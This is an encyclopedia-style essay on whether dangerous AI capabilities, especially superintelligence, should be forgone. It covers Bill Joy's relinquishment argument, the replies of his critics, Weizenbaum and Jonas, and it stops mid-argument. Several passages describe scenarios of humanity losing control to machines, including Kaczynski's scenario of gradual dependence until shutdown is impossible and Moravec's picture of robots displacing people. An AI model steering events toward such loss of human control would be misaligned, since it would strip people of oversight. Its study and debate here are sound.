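# Relinquishment and differential technological development: should dangerous AI capabilities be forgone on moral grounds?

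## What it means to forgo a technology on moral grounds

Relinquishment is the deliberate choice not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, on the grounds that it is too dangerous or that building it would be wrong. The computer scientist Bill Joy popularized the term in 2000 by urging relinquishment in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Most of the argument now concerns artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly everything. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators believe nobody should build such a system, even if it becomes possible. Opponents argue that another company or country will build it anyway, or that the world would lose too much without it. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an alternative called differential technological development, which means slowing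 dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

The dispute is harder to follow than it need be, because people say "we can't have this" and mean quite different things by it.

### Four judgements

A family is thinking of putting a swimming pool in the garden. The builder says they can't, because the soil is only half a metre deep over granite and no machine that could cut the rock will fit through the gate. The neighbour says they mustn't, because the hole would undermine the wall of her house. The parents might find that they don't want a pool, since nobody in the family much likes swimming. Or they might want one badly and still decide not to dig yet, because their youngest is two.

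Only the builder has made a claim about the world. He is right or wrong about the granite whatever the family wants, and a smaller machine could prove him wrong. The neighbour's wall, the parents' tastes and the child's age all bear on what the family should do about a pool it is able to dig. Those are choices, and each could change for a different reason. An engineer could shore up the wall, the parents' tastes may change, and the family will no longer have a reason to wait once the two-year-old learns to swim.

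People make the same four judgements about superintelligence. One of them, that nobody can build it, is a factual claim. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein holds that there is no risk of superintelligence coming, as Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported in November 2026. She worries instead about the people who control AI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the weaker claim that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing real work far less well than forecasts of imminent superintelligence imply. Evidence, not ethics, will settle whether Prescod-Weinstein is right. If she is, there is no superintelligence to relinquish, and the moral argument about it has no practical use.

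The claim that nobody may ever build superintelligence is a moral one. Senator Bernie Sanders put it into a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. OpenAI has ruled out only a way of building it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than do so in a way that gave up human control.

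Whether people want the technology is another separate question. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that people will soon have to decide how far past their own intelligence they want AI to go. A public could reject a harmless technology because it doesn't want it, and could also want a ruinous one.

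Forgoing a technology can also mean "not yet", which listeners often hear as "never". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object to building smarter-than-human minds before anyone knows how to do it safely. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, they ask for treaties that would keep governments as well as companies from building superintelligence. But Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that both of them would think it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds.

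Defenders of development also mix judgements about whether stopping is feasible with judgements about whether it is desirable. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI gave the great upside of AI as its reason for thinking it neither "possible" nor "desirable" to stop. A great upside is a good reason not to want to stop, but it affects whether anyone could stop only indirectly, by tempting others to continue. Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, similarly called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

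"Nobody can stop it" is a forecast of what a great many people will choose, unlike the builder's remark about granite. When the head of a leading AI company makes this forecast, his own choices are among those he is predicting. The forecast may still be right, but Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, urged the industry in November 2026 to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. The statistician Will Fithian retorted that Wang had not promised that Meta would slow down, Common Dreams reported.

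### Terms

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). It covers any intellect that "vastly outperforms" the cleverest people at nearly everything, and social skills and wisdom count as well as scientific creativity. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community can do things no single person can, but it does not qualify either because it is too loosely connected to count as one intellect. Bostrom notes, for example, that you cannot have a conversation with it. So a system could surpass every mathematician and programmer and still not meet the definition. The definition also relies on words like "vastly" that regulators cannot measure, so people who draft limits use proxies such as the amount of computation used to train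 a system.

A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone asks it to. Most law restricts how capabilities are used, so it forbids poisoning people but not practicing chemistry. Relinquishment means forgoing the capability itself. A company that trains a model able to break into computer networks has created that capability even if it then blocks customers from using it, and a thief who copies the model may get the capability without the block.

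Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Bostrom thought it crucial that designers give a superintelligence human-friendly motivations from the start, since it might become too powerful for anyone to stop. An aligned system could still be dangerous, because one that faithfully serves its user would do so even if that user were a tyrant. OpenAI also concedes that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

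An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Such a loss could happen even if people survive, for example under a worldwide tyranny with no way out. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, estimates the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams, though nobody has a way to measure that probability.

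Knowledge or equipment is dual use when it serves both harmful and beneficial ends. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes a recent example. Anthropic published an attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of codes that cryptographers had thought safe even from quantum computers. Nobody can carry out the attack, because the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. But a method for breaking a code is useful both to thieves and to cryptographers, who can use it to find what to repair. Here, a fairly simple change to closely related codes could block the attack. The MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that he wants the owners of the best AI models to try to break cryptography, since nothing else would give people reason to trust it.

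### Ways of holding back

People who want to restrain a technology may have any of five courses in mind. They differ in what stops and for how long.

| Course | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Relinquishment | Work on a capability, and sometimes the research behind it, by whoever makes the choice | As long as they stand by their judgement |
| Moratorium | A stated kind of work, by everyone the halt covers | Until stated conditions hold |
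| Permanent ban | Whatever the law or treaty defines and forbids | Indefinitely, unless lawmakers repeal it |
| Slowing down | Nothing outright; the work goes on at a lower speed | As long as the brake stays on |
| Differential development | Dangerous work slows or waits while protective work speeds up | Usually until the protection is ready |

Relinquishment and a ban can cover the same work, but relinquishment is voluntary, whereas a ban also binds those who would rather continue. A single laboratory can relinquish a technology, but only a state or a group of states can ban it. Even a "permanent" ban can be repealed, because no legislature can bind its successors. Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that, under the current American bills, a pause on systems whose training takes more than 10^25 operations would end once a federal review process was running,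 while the prohibition on superintelligence would last until Congress voted to undo it.

The same decision can be given different labels. Anthropic put off pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text) for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a delay in an essay, while StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called it a pause. Either word is accurate if one adds that the halt covers one stage of work on one model at one company. It is much narrower than the general pause that Amodei rejects in the same essay. Other proposals combine several courses in sequence. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research at once and then negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume research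 only if China refused a deal, and then as slowly as it safely could.

### The position in late 2026

For most of its history, this debate concerned machines nobody knew how to build. That has changed, though how far is disputed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, finds that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgement is less advanced. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot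 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong, at the research group Epoch AI, tried six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Progress inside the companies may be faster than outsiders can see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a METR investigation that put Anthropic's recent rate of advance at about twice the earlier one, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. None of this amounts to superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, but it has led the developers themselves to talk of limits. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive backed a government power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems, and hours later OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative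 to people (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

### What the argument has to establish

Suppose someone wants to show that the world ought to forgo superintelligence. Calling it dangerous is not enough, since people accept dangerous things every day and are often right to. The argument needs four claims:

1. Building the capability is wrong.
2. Refusing to build it would change what happens.
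3. The cost of refusing is acceptable.
4. People can make the refusal hold.

Amodei denies all four in the sentence where he calls stopping infeasible and undesirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, so building it is not wrong. He thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, and they might if democracies refused, so refusal would change who builds AI, not whether anyone does. He also thinks the benefits are too great to give up. "Infeasible" means that a halt would not hold. He adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost its belief in safe AI. This is a large concession, because it means the wrongness of building would be enough to stop at least one company, whatever its rivals did. "Infeasible" can then only describe halting everyone.

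Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown in one country cannot be enough. He therefore concludes that governments must try for an agreement and work through the difficulty of a halt, which his opponent treats as a reason not to attempt one.

Two of the most common objections to forgoing a technology, that the world loses its benefits and that someone else builds it anyway, cannot both hold in full. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) presents them as alternatives, stating that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers. If someone else builds the technology, the world still gets it, but later or from a worse developer. If nobody builds it, the refusal has achieved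 its aim. A critic can argue that refusing would cause some delay and some shift of power, but not that the world would lose the technology entirely and that others would also build it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) similarly objects that a proposed ban is both futile and potentially dangerous, but if the ban would stop nobody, the danger has to come from its side effects.

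Whether a refusal to build a technology can be enforced depends partly on hardware. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, writing for OpenAI in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a leading AI system still needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so governments could control it without intruding on ordinary lives any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do. They allow, on the same If Anyone Builds It page, that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. If they are right, a refusal that covers finished systems but not research gets harder to maintain each year. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, adds that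 the better inspectors can tell dangerous AI work from the rest, the more of the rest can continue.

How strong each claim must be depends on which course someone is defending. A permanent ban needs the strong version of all four: building is wrong under any conditions we can foresee, refusing would keep the capability from ever appearing, the world can do without every benefit that only superintelligence would bring, and governments can enforce the ban for generations. For a moratorium, building need only be wrong under present conditions, refusing need only delay the capability, the world need only wait longer for the benefits, and the halt need only last until conditions change. A company that postpones one training run by six weeks needs hardly any of this. So showing that no ban could last a century barely weakens the case for a five-year halt. An engineer who resigns because she thinks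 the work is wrong in itself may need only the claim about wrongness, since she can have good reason not to take part even if her employer fills the post within a week.

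## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy led the development of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and became its chief scientist. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000, Joy (2000) wrote that he might be making tools for a technology that would replace the human species. He did not resign, because he still believed that reliable software made the world safer, but he wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop this work if he came to believe the opposite.

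Joy's unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and he was shaken to hear someone with Kurzweil's record treat them as a near-term possibility.

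### The argument in steps

The essay is partly a memoir, and Joy never sets out his argument in order. It comes to this:

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves.
2. Using these technologies takes knowledge, not rare materials or large plants.
3. Companies are developing all three for profit, in competition with one another.
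4. Small groups, or even single people, will therefore be able to cause destruction that once took a state, by malice or by accident.
5. Defences would come too late, or would be as dangerous as the threat.
6. The benefits of these technologies do not justify a serious risk of human extinction.
7. So people should limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy thought self-copying set these technologies apart from earlier weapons. A bomb goes off once, but an organism or a machine that copies itself can keep spreading after its maker has lost control. He feared a "white plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by his family's murder, releases a disease that kills selectively. He also feared "gray goo", a mass of tiny replicating machines. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had warned that such machines could reduce the living world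 to dust within days, and Joy thought one laboratory accident might be enough to cause this.

Joy called the general danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". A nuclear weapon requires materials that almost nobody can get, and the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the twentieth century also tended to be large, so governments can watch for them. Joy pointed out that ideas need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them. This is why his remedy includes restricting knowledge. The law can usually control dangerous materials and leave knowledge alone, but where no material is scarce, there is little besides knowledge to control.

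Joy's only moral premise is that the benefits don't justify the risk, and it is the premise he argues for least. He says that if unlimited access to knowledge puts everyone in clear danger of extinction, common sense demands that people reconsider that access. To show how large the danger might be, he cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a better than even chance of making it through. Neither figure is based on measurement, though the argument would still hold if the risk were much lower. Joy's case rests on danger. He does not claim that making a self-copying machine would be wrong even if it were safe, so good evidence of safety would defeat his case.

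### Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy makes a separate argument about intelligent machines that does not depend on terrorists or accidents. He found it in a passage quoted in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If machines can do everything better than people, people may let them make more and more decisions because those decisions turn out better, until society is too complex for any human to run. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide, although nobody chose to give them power. Alternatively, people may keep control of the machines, but that control would belong to a small elite that no longer needed anyone else's labour. The elite might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless, or look after them like domestic animals if it were kind.

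Kurzweil reveals only on the next page that the passage is by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but he still saw some merit in the passage and thought it deserved an answer.

Joy found support for it in the work of Hans Moravec, a leading robotics researcher. Moravec compares humans to the marsupials of South America, almost all of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, he argues, robotic industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Taxes on the robots' output might support people in comfort for a long while, but Moravec expects robots to replace us eventually.

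Joy took these worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is not very reassuring, since Kaczynski's imagined society loses the ability to switch its machines off by getting used to them. But neither scenario is inevitable, because Moravec's depends on machines competing for resources for themselves, and Kaczynski's depends on people letting every alternative to the machines lapse. Laws could try to prevent both by restricting what machines may own and decide. So this argument supports limits on how people use intelligent machines at least as well as it supports never building them.

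### Los Alamos

Joy also used the atomic bomb to explain why clever people with good intentions might build something ruinous. J. Robert Oppenheimer led the effort at Los Alamos because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Shortly after Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of the physicists suggested stopping. Oppenheimer argued that they should continue because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, should know about atomic weapons in advance. Joy found this reason a bit strange. He thought it more likely that the project continued because it had built up momentum, with the first test so close. The physicists went ahead with that test even though they had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere, a danger that a revised calculation put at three in a million.

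Joy guesses that momentum kept the Los Alamos scientists working, but the United States was still at war with Japan, which gave them another possible reason to continue. Joy himself cites Americans' strong desire to end that war when he explains why President Truman would have struggled to order a harmless demonstration of the bomb. So Los Alamos is a better example of people finding a new reason to continue a project when their first one disappears than of a project continuing for no reason. Joy expected money and competition to motivate the people developing the newer technologies.

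### What Joy proposed

Joy arrives at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He considers moving humanity off the Earth before disaster strikes, but asks who would take responsibility for the people left behind, and suspects that the settlers would take their problems with them. He also considers Drexler's proposal for a shield of nanomachines that would act as an immune system for the living world. Joy replies that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that this one could attack the biosphere. He says little about defences against engineered diseases and robots, except that they face similar difficulties. This is too quick, because a vaccine is a defence against disease and is far less dangerous than a plague.

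Having ruled out other options, Joy calls relinquishment the only realistic alternative and turns to how anyone could verify it. He argues that verification becomes harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. In 1945, military and commercial nuclear work were fairly easy to separate, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The distinction is less clear in genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. These fields would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and in computer networks as well as laboratories. Joy expects companies and individuals to resist the loss of secrecy and privacy, and suggests new intellectual property protections to make inspections more acceptable.

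He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle on violations even if they suffered greatly for it. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that a London group, the Institute for Social Invention, had already proposed such an oath for scientists, engineers and executives.

Joy holds defences to a stricter standard than relinquishment. He dismisses shields as unachievable in the time available, but worldwide agreement and inspection might be unachievable too. And if a small group can cause mass destruction, a single group that ignores the agreement could defeat it.

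Joy's best answer comes from his discussion of biological weapons, which the United States abandoned partly because they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to duplicate. If a weapon is hard to invent but easy to copy, small groups have to wait for a large developer to create it first. Stopping the large developers would then also stop the small groups, at least for a time, without requiring inspectors to monitor every small group. Joy does not make this argument explicitly for the other technologies, but his proposal depends on it.

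Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, observed that Joy offered little practical help beyond relinquishment. In an interview with Reiss (2003), *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Joy said that he stood by everything he had written but was holding back a book of prescriptions because they weren't good enough. By then he wanted scientists to police themselves and said that centralized government strategies don't work, so it is unclear who would run the inspections he had called for in 2000.

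### The first replies

Joy's early critics each proposed an alternative that his process of elimination had skipped. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real and wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he opposed giving up whole fields and favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means forgoing specific dangerous applications and keeping the rest. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, had proposed such a guideline, under which nanotechnologists would not develop physical things able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Kurzweil also liked a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which a machine carries no instructions for copying itself and has to fetch them from a secure central server.

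Kurzweil's main objections to broader limits were that they would deny treatments to millions of people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. There was also no central nanotechnology programme to close, since the field had grown out of a trend towards smaller parts in every kind of technology.

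Joy could fairly reply that he never asked for so much. He wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", and thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he didn't say which kinds of knowledge he wanted to limit, so Kurzweil had to guess. Joy has a stronger reply on enforcement. If researchers may publish everything needed to make a replicator, a ban on making one will do little to stop someone willing to break it. Narrow bans also let permitted work go on beside forbidden work, often with the same equipment, and Joy thought this situation was the hardest to inspect.

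Kurzweil warned that a broad ban would drive work underground, where it would escape ethics and regulation. The strength of this warning depends on how much the work costs. Terrorists can continue work that already fits in a small laboratory, but they will struggle to advance a field that needs years of corporate investment. A broad ban could therefore slow such a field even if some of the work continued underground.

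Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People had feared that they would destroy computer networks, but defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that a lethal threat would provoke a much stronger response. That may be true, but people built their defences against computer viruses through years of minor outbreaks, and Joy worried that the first outbreak of something lethal might be a major one.

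The philosopher Max More wrote a harsher reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), for the Extropy Institute, a think tank that wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. He also sent the argument to the press in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000). More thought that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. If only some of them did, the responsible would disarm and leave the technologies to the hateful. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences.

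More also called relinquishment unethical. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. Relinquishment looks like a good bet only if it too requires little sacrifice and is likely to work, and More thought neither was true. Billions of people would go on suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He added that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because mere survival was not enough for him.

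Joy has a good answer about disarmament. If a weapon is hard to invent but easy to copy, the responsible country that builds it first may end up arming everyone else. His answer about disease is weaker. He told Reiss that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine, which may be true of cholera but not of Parkinson's. More's point about likelihood also stands, since Joy never estimates how far relinquishment would reduce the risk. The claim that survival is not enough is the least persuasive part of the reply. Extinction would end the search for knowledge too, and people who would accept that risk for transcendence would be imposing it on people who wouldn't.

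John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out. Their first reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), accused him of tunnel vision. They wrote that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were easy. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), gives examples. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable until protesters, regulators and shoppers turned against them. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up in other crops.

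Brown and Duguid also doubted that replicators could run wild. They argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. The first artificial replicators would be feeble and would work only in carefully controlled conditions, so people could contain them by controlling those conditions. Brown and Duguid thought the refusal of individual scientists seemed a weak response to the threat Joy described, and they called for new institutions like those governments created to deal with nuclear energy.

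These examples show that societies can slow a technology that companies want to sell. But the nuclear example covers only power stations, and over the same decades governments built thousands of nuclear weapons despite widespread public dread. Most of the checks Brown and Duguid describe also worked only after people had seen something go wrong, and Joy feared accidents that nobody would survive to learn from. Joy did propose social responses himself, such as treaties and inspections. Brown and Duguid hardly disagree with him about the value of warnings. They hoped that society would respond and prove him wrong, as they thought it had with Malthus, and said that this would make it all the more right to have raised the alarm.

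Brown and Duguid were wrong about machines. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the language or common sense of a five-year-old. They cited a conference where robotics experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five. Computers now learn from huge amounts of text and converse fluently. Brown and Duguid had criticized futurists for projecting the technology of the moment into the future, but they made much the same mistake by assuming its limitations would last.

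### The dated predictions

Joy's predictions about nanotechnology have held up poorly. He thought the "enabling breakthrough" to assemblers, machines that would build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, or by 2020, though not necessarily assemblers themselves. No breakthrough has put them within reach. He also expected molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, to become enormously lucrative by about 2010, but the industry stayed with silicon. Kurzweil thought self-replicating nanomachines were probably more than two decades away, and Brown and Duguid thought useful nanotechnology was probably decades off, so their forecasts were more accurate.

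Joy's prediction about robots is still open. He thought an intelligent robot could be possible by 2030, because computers would by then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That requires computing power to double about every 18 months for 30 years. The inference was weak when he made it, because people could have computers that powerful and still not know how to write an intelligent program. But AI has since improved in large part because developers trained larger models with more computing power. Joy also thought an intelligent robot would be a small step away from one that could make evolved copies of itself, and no machine does that without people and factories.

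### What carries over to AI

Joy's premise about materials fits today's AI worst. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *May / June 2000 Bulletin* (2000) carried the prediction that powerful new technologies would be small, portable and usable by small groups, and therefore hard to control. The most capable AI systems need very large data centres, which a government could control without banning any books. At least for now, this removes the part of Joy's proposal that most offended his critics.

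The hardware requirement may not last. In a later interview with the journalist Steven Levy, excerpted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*, Joy compared a very big computer to a time warp because it lets a rich company do today what a phone might do ten years later. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something similar with laptops. If the requirement falls that far, knowledge will again be the main thing left to control. Joy doesn't seem to have treated AI as something to forgo entirely. Lifeboat Foundation's *50 Years of Advancements* describes him as an investor in an AI company and an unpaid adviser to it.

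The premise about self-copying holds in part for AI. Anyone who has the file containing a trained model can copy it in moments, but each copy needs hardware to run on. Brown and Duguid's point about surroundings therefore applies better to AI than to a virus, which finds hosts without anyone supplying them. Joy's description of commercial competition fits AI almost exactly, except that only a few companies can afford to compete to build the most capable systems. Small groups cannot build these systems, though they could misuse one that they rent or steal.

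The argument Joy took from Kaczynski still applies almost unchanged, because it does not depend on equipment being cheap. People can come to rely on machines in a data centre as easily as on machines at home, and expensive machines make control by a small elite more likely.

Relinquishment suits leading AI models better than the technologies Joy had in mind. His case required a technology to be hard to invent but easy to copy, so that stopping a few large developers would keep the capability from everyone else. That was doubtful for genetic engineering, which many laboratories could already do in 2000. Training a leading AI model is far harder than copying one. But relinquishment would require developers to stop before they finish training a model, because once copies circulate, nobody can be sure of getting them all back.

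## Moral reasons never to build a capability

Joy objected to technologies because they were dangerous, so good evidence that one was safe would have left him with no case against it. Other people object to certain capabilities for reasons that such evidence would not fully answer. They hold that some work should be left to human beings, that the people at risk were never asked, that the machines might suffer, or that humanity would lose control of its own affairs even if everything went well. The philosopher Hans Jonas also argued from danger, but he thought some stakes were too high to gamble at almost any odds. Few of these objections would forbid a capability permanently, and most also apply to much besides superintelligence.

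### Work that belongs to people

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but people confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. This appalled Weizenbaum. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain tasks even if they can. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. According to *Joe and Eliza*, in Invention & Technology, he called the idea of a computer serving as a judge, therapist or teacher "a monstrous obscenity".

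He did not think the machines would be too stupid for the work. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, repeated a line from the book in which he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. His objection runs roughly like this:

1. A computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.
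2. Therapy, judging and similar work require one person to deal with another as a whole person.
3. People who get this treatment from a machine come to think of themselves as objects, and the culture around them comes to share that view.
4. That price is too high, whatever else the treatment achieves.
5. So nobody should give such work to computers.

Weizenbaum supported the third step with the example of surgeons. While operating, they have to think of a patient as something to cut and sew, but he wrote that after years of this, many see everyone that way, themselves most of all. He feared that patients would necessarily learn the same view from a computer therapist.

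The main early objection came from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In a draft review of Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and then contradicted them, and that his position, taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology. A month later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment if its makers took the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side effects.

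Weizenbaum compared computer therapy to lobotomy, which "cures" some disorders while harming the patient in other ways. McCarthy answered that lobotomy doesn't cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. By that standard, a program that taught patients to see themselves as objects would fail its trial, so no special moral rule against it would be needed. If a program passed, it is hard to see what objection would remain. McCarthy had no program to recommend and thought it was too early to work on one.

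Weizenbaum's best reply is that a medical trial could not detect the harm he feared. A trial compares patients who get the treatment with patients who don't, and both groups live in the same society. If computer therapy changed everyone's idea of what a human being is, both groups would change together and the trial would show no difference. Weizenbaum had this kind of harm in mind when he wrote that machine therapy would induce an image of humanity "prohibitively costly to human culture". But nobody knows how to measure it, and computers would not be its only cause. *The Limits of Computation*, a journal article, quotes him as writing that computers had merely amplified older pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of man. Those pressures would remain even if computers were never used for therapy.

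McCarthy also denied that a computer's intelligence must stay alien. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently from most people, yet arrive at surprisingly similar views. The example is weaker than he thought, because those people have human bodies and human families. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) added that machines might one day know more about people than people do, just as people know more about dogs and apes than those animals know about themselves. But a vet could know everything about a dog without having a dog's concerns. Weizenbaum's point was about sharing a life, which knowledge alone might not make possible.

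How long the prohibition lasts depends on which of Weizenbaum's reasons one accepts. If a machine must always be alien, the prohibition is permanent. But his book also makes a milder argument, that because nobody knows how to make computers wise, people should not *now* give them tasks that need wisdom. Ben Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, a note to McCarthy, suggested that a computer's unfitness for a role may be a technical judgement and not a moral one. Technical judgements stop applying when the technology improves. Weizenbaum also complains that large programs are incomprehensible. The University of St Andrews gives the example that someone may know how the chess computer Deep Blue works and still not know the reason for a particular move. If engineers learned to extract those reasons, this complaint would no longer apply.

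As an argument against superintelligence, this reasoning is both too broad and too narrow, since it would keep a crude program from acting as a therapist but would not stop a superintelligence from designing drugs. It also restricts tasks rather than capabilities, so somebody could still build a machine able to judge criminals as long as it was never used in court.

Weizenbaum also objected to some research, as RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of the book, noted. He criticized speech recognition, writing that its chief sponsor, the Defense Department, saw it as a long step towards a fully automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for snooping. The *New York Times* had reported in August 1975 that the National Security Agency was using computers to sort through virtually all the cable and telex traffic leaving the United States. Weizenbaum inferred that only technical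 limits kept telephone calls out of the operation. Speech recognition has since removed much of that obstacle, but it also captions films for deaf people and takes dictation from people who can't type. So besides foreseeing a bad use, an objector would have to show that the bad uses outweigh the good ones, or that no law could allow the captions and forbid the snooping.

### Stakes too large for a bet

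Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Older ethics, he thought, dealt mostly with what people do to those around them, and experience could tell them roughly what would follow. Modern technology reaches across the planet and into the distant future, where experience is a poor guide. His argument, applied to a technology, is this:

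1. Humanity ought to go on existing, and no generation has the right to end it.
2. Some technologies could end it, or change people so much that whatever survived would no longer be genuinely human.
3. Nobody can work out reliable odds for an act without precedent.
4. When humanity itself is at stake and forecasts conflict, people should act on the grave forecast.
5. So nobody may build such a technology while a serious forecast of ruin stands.

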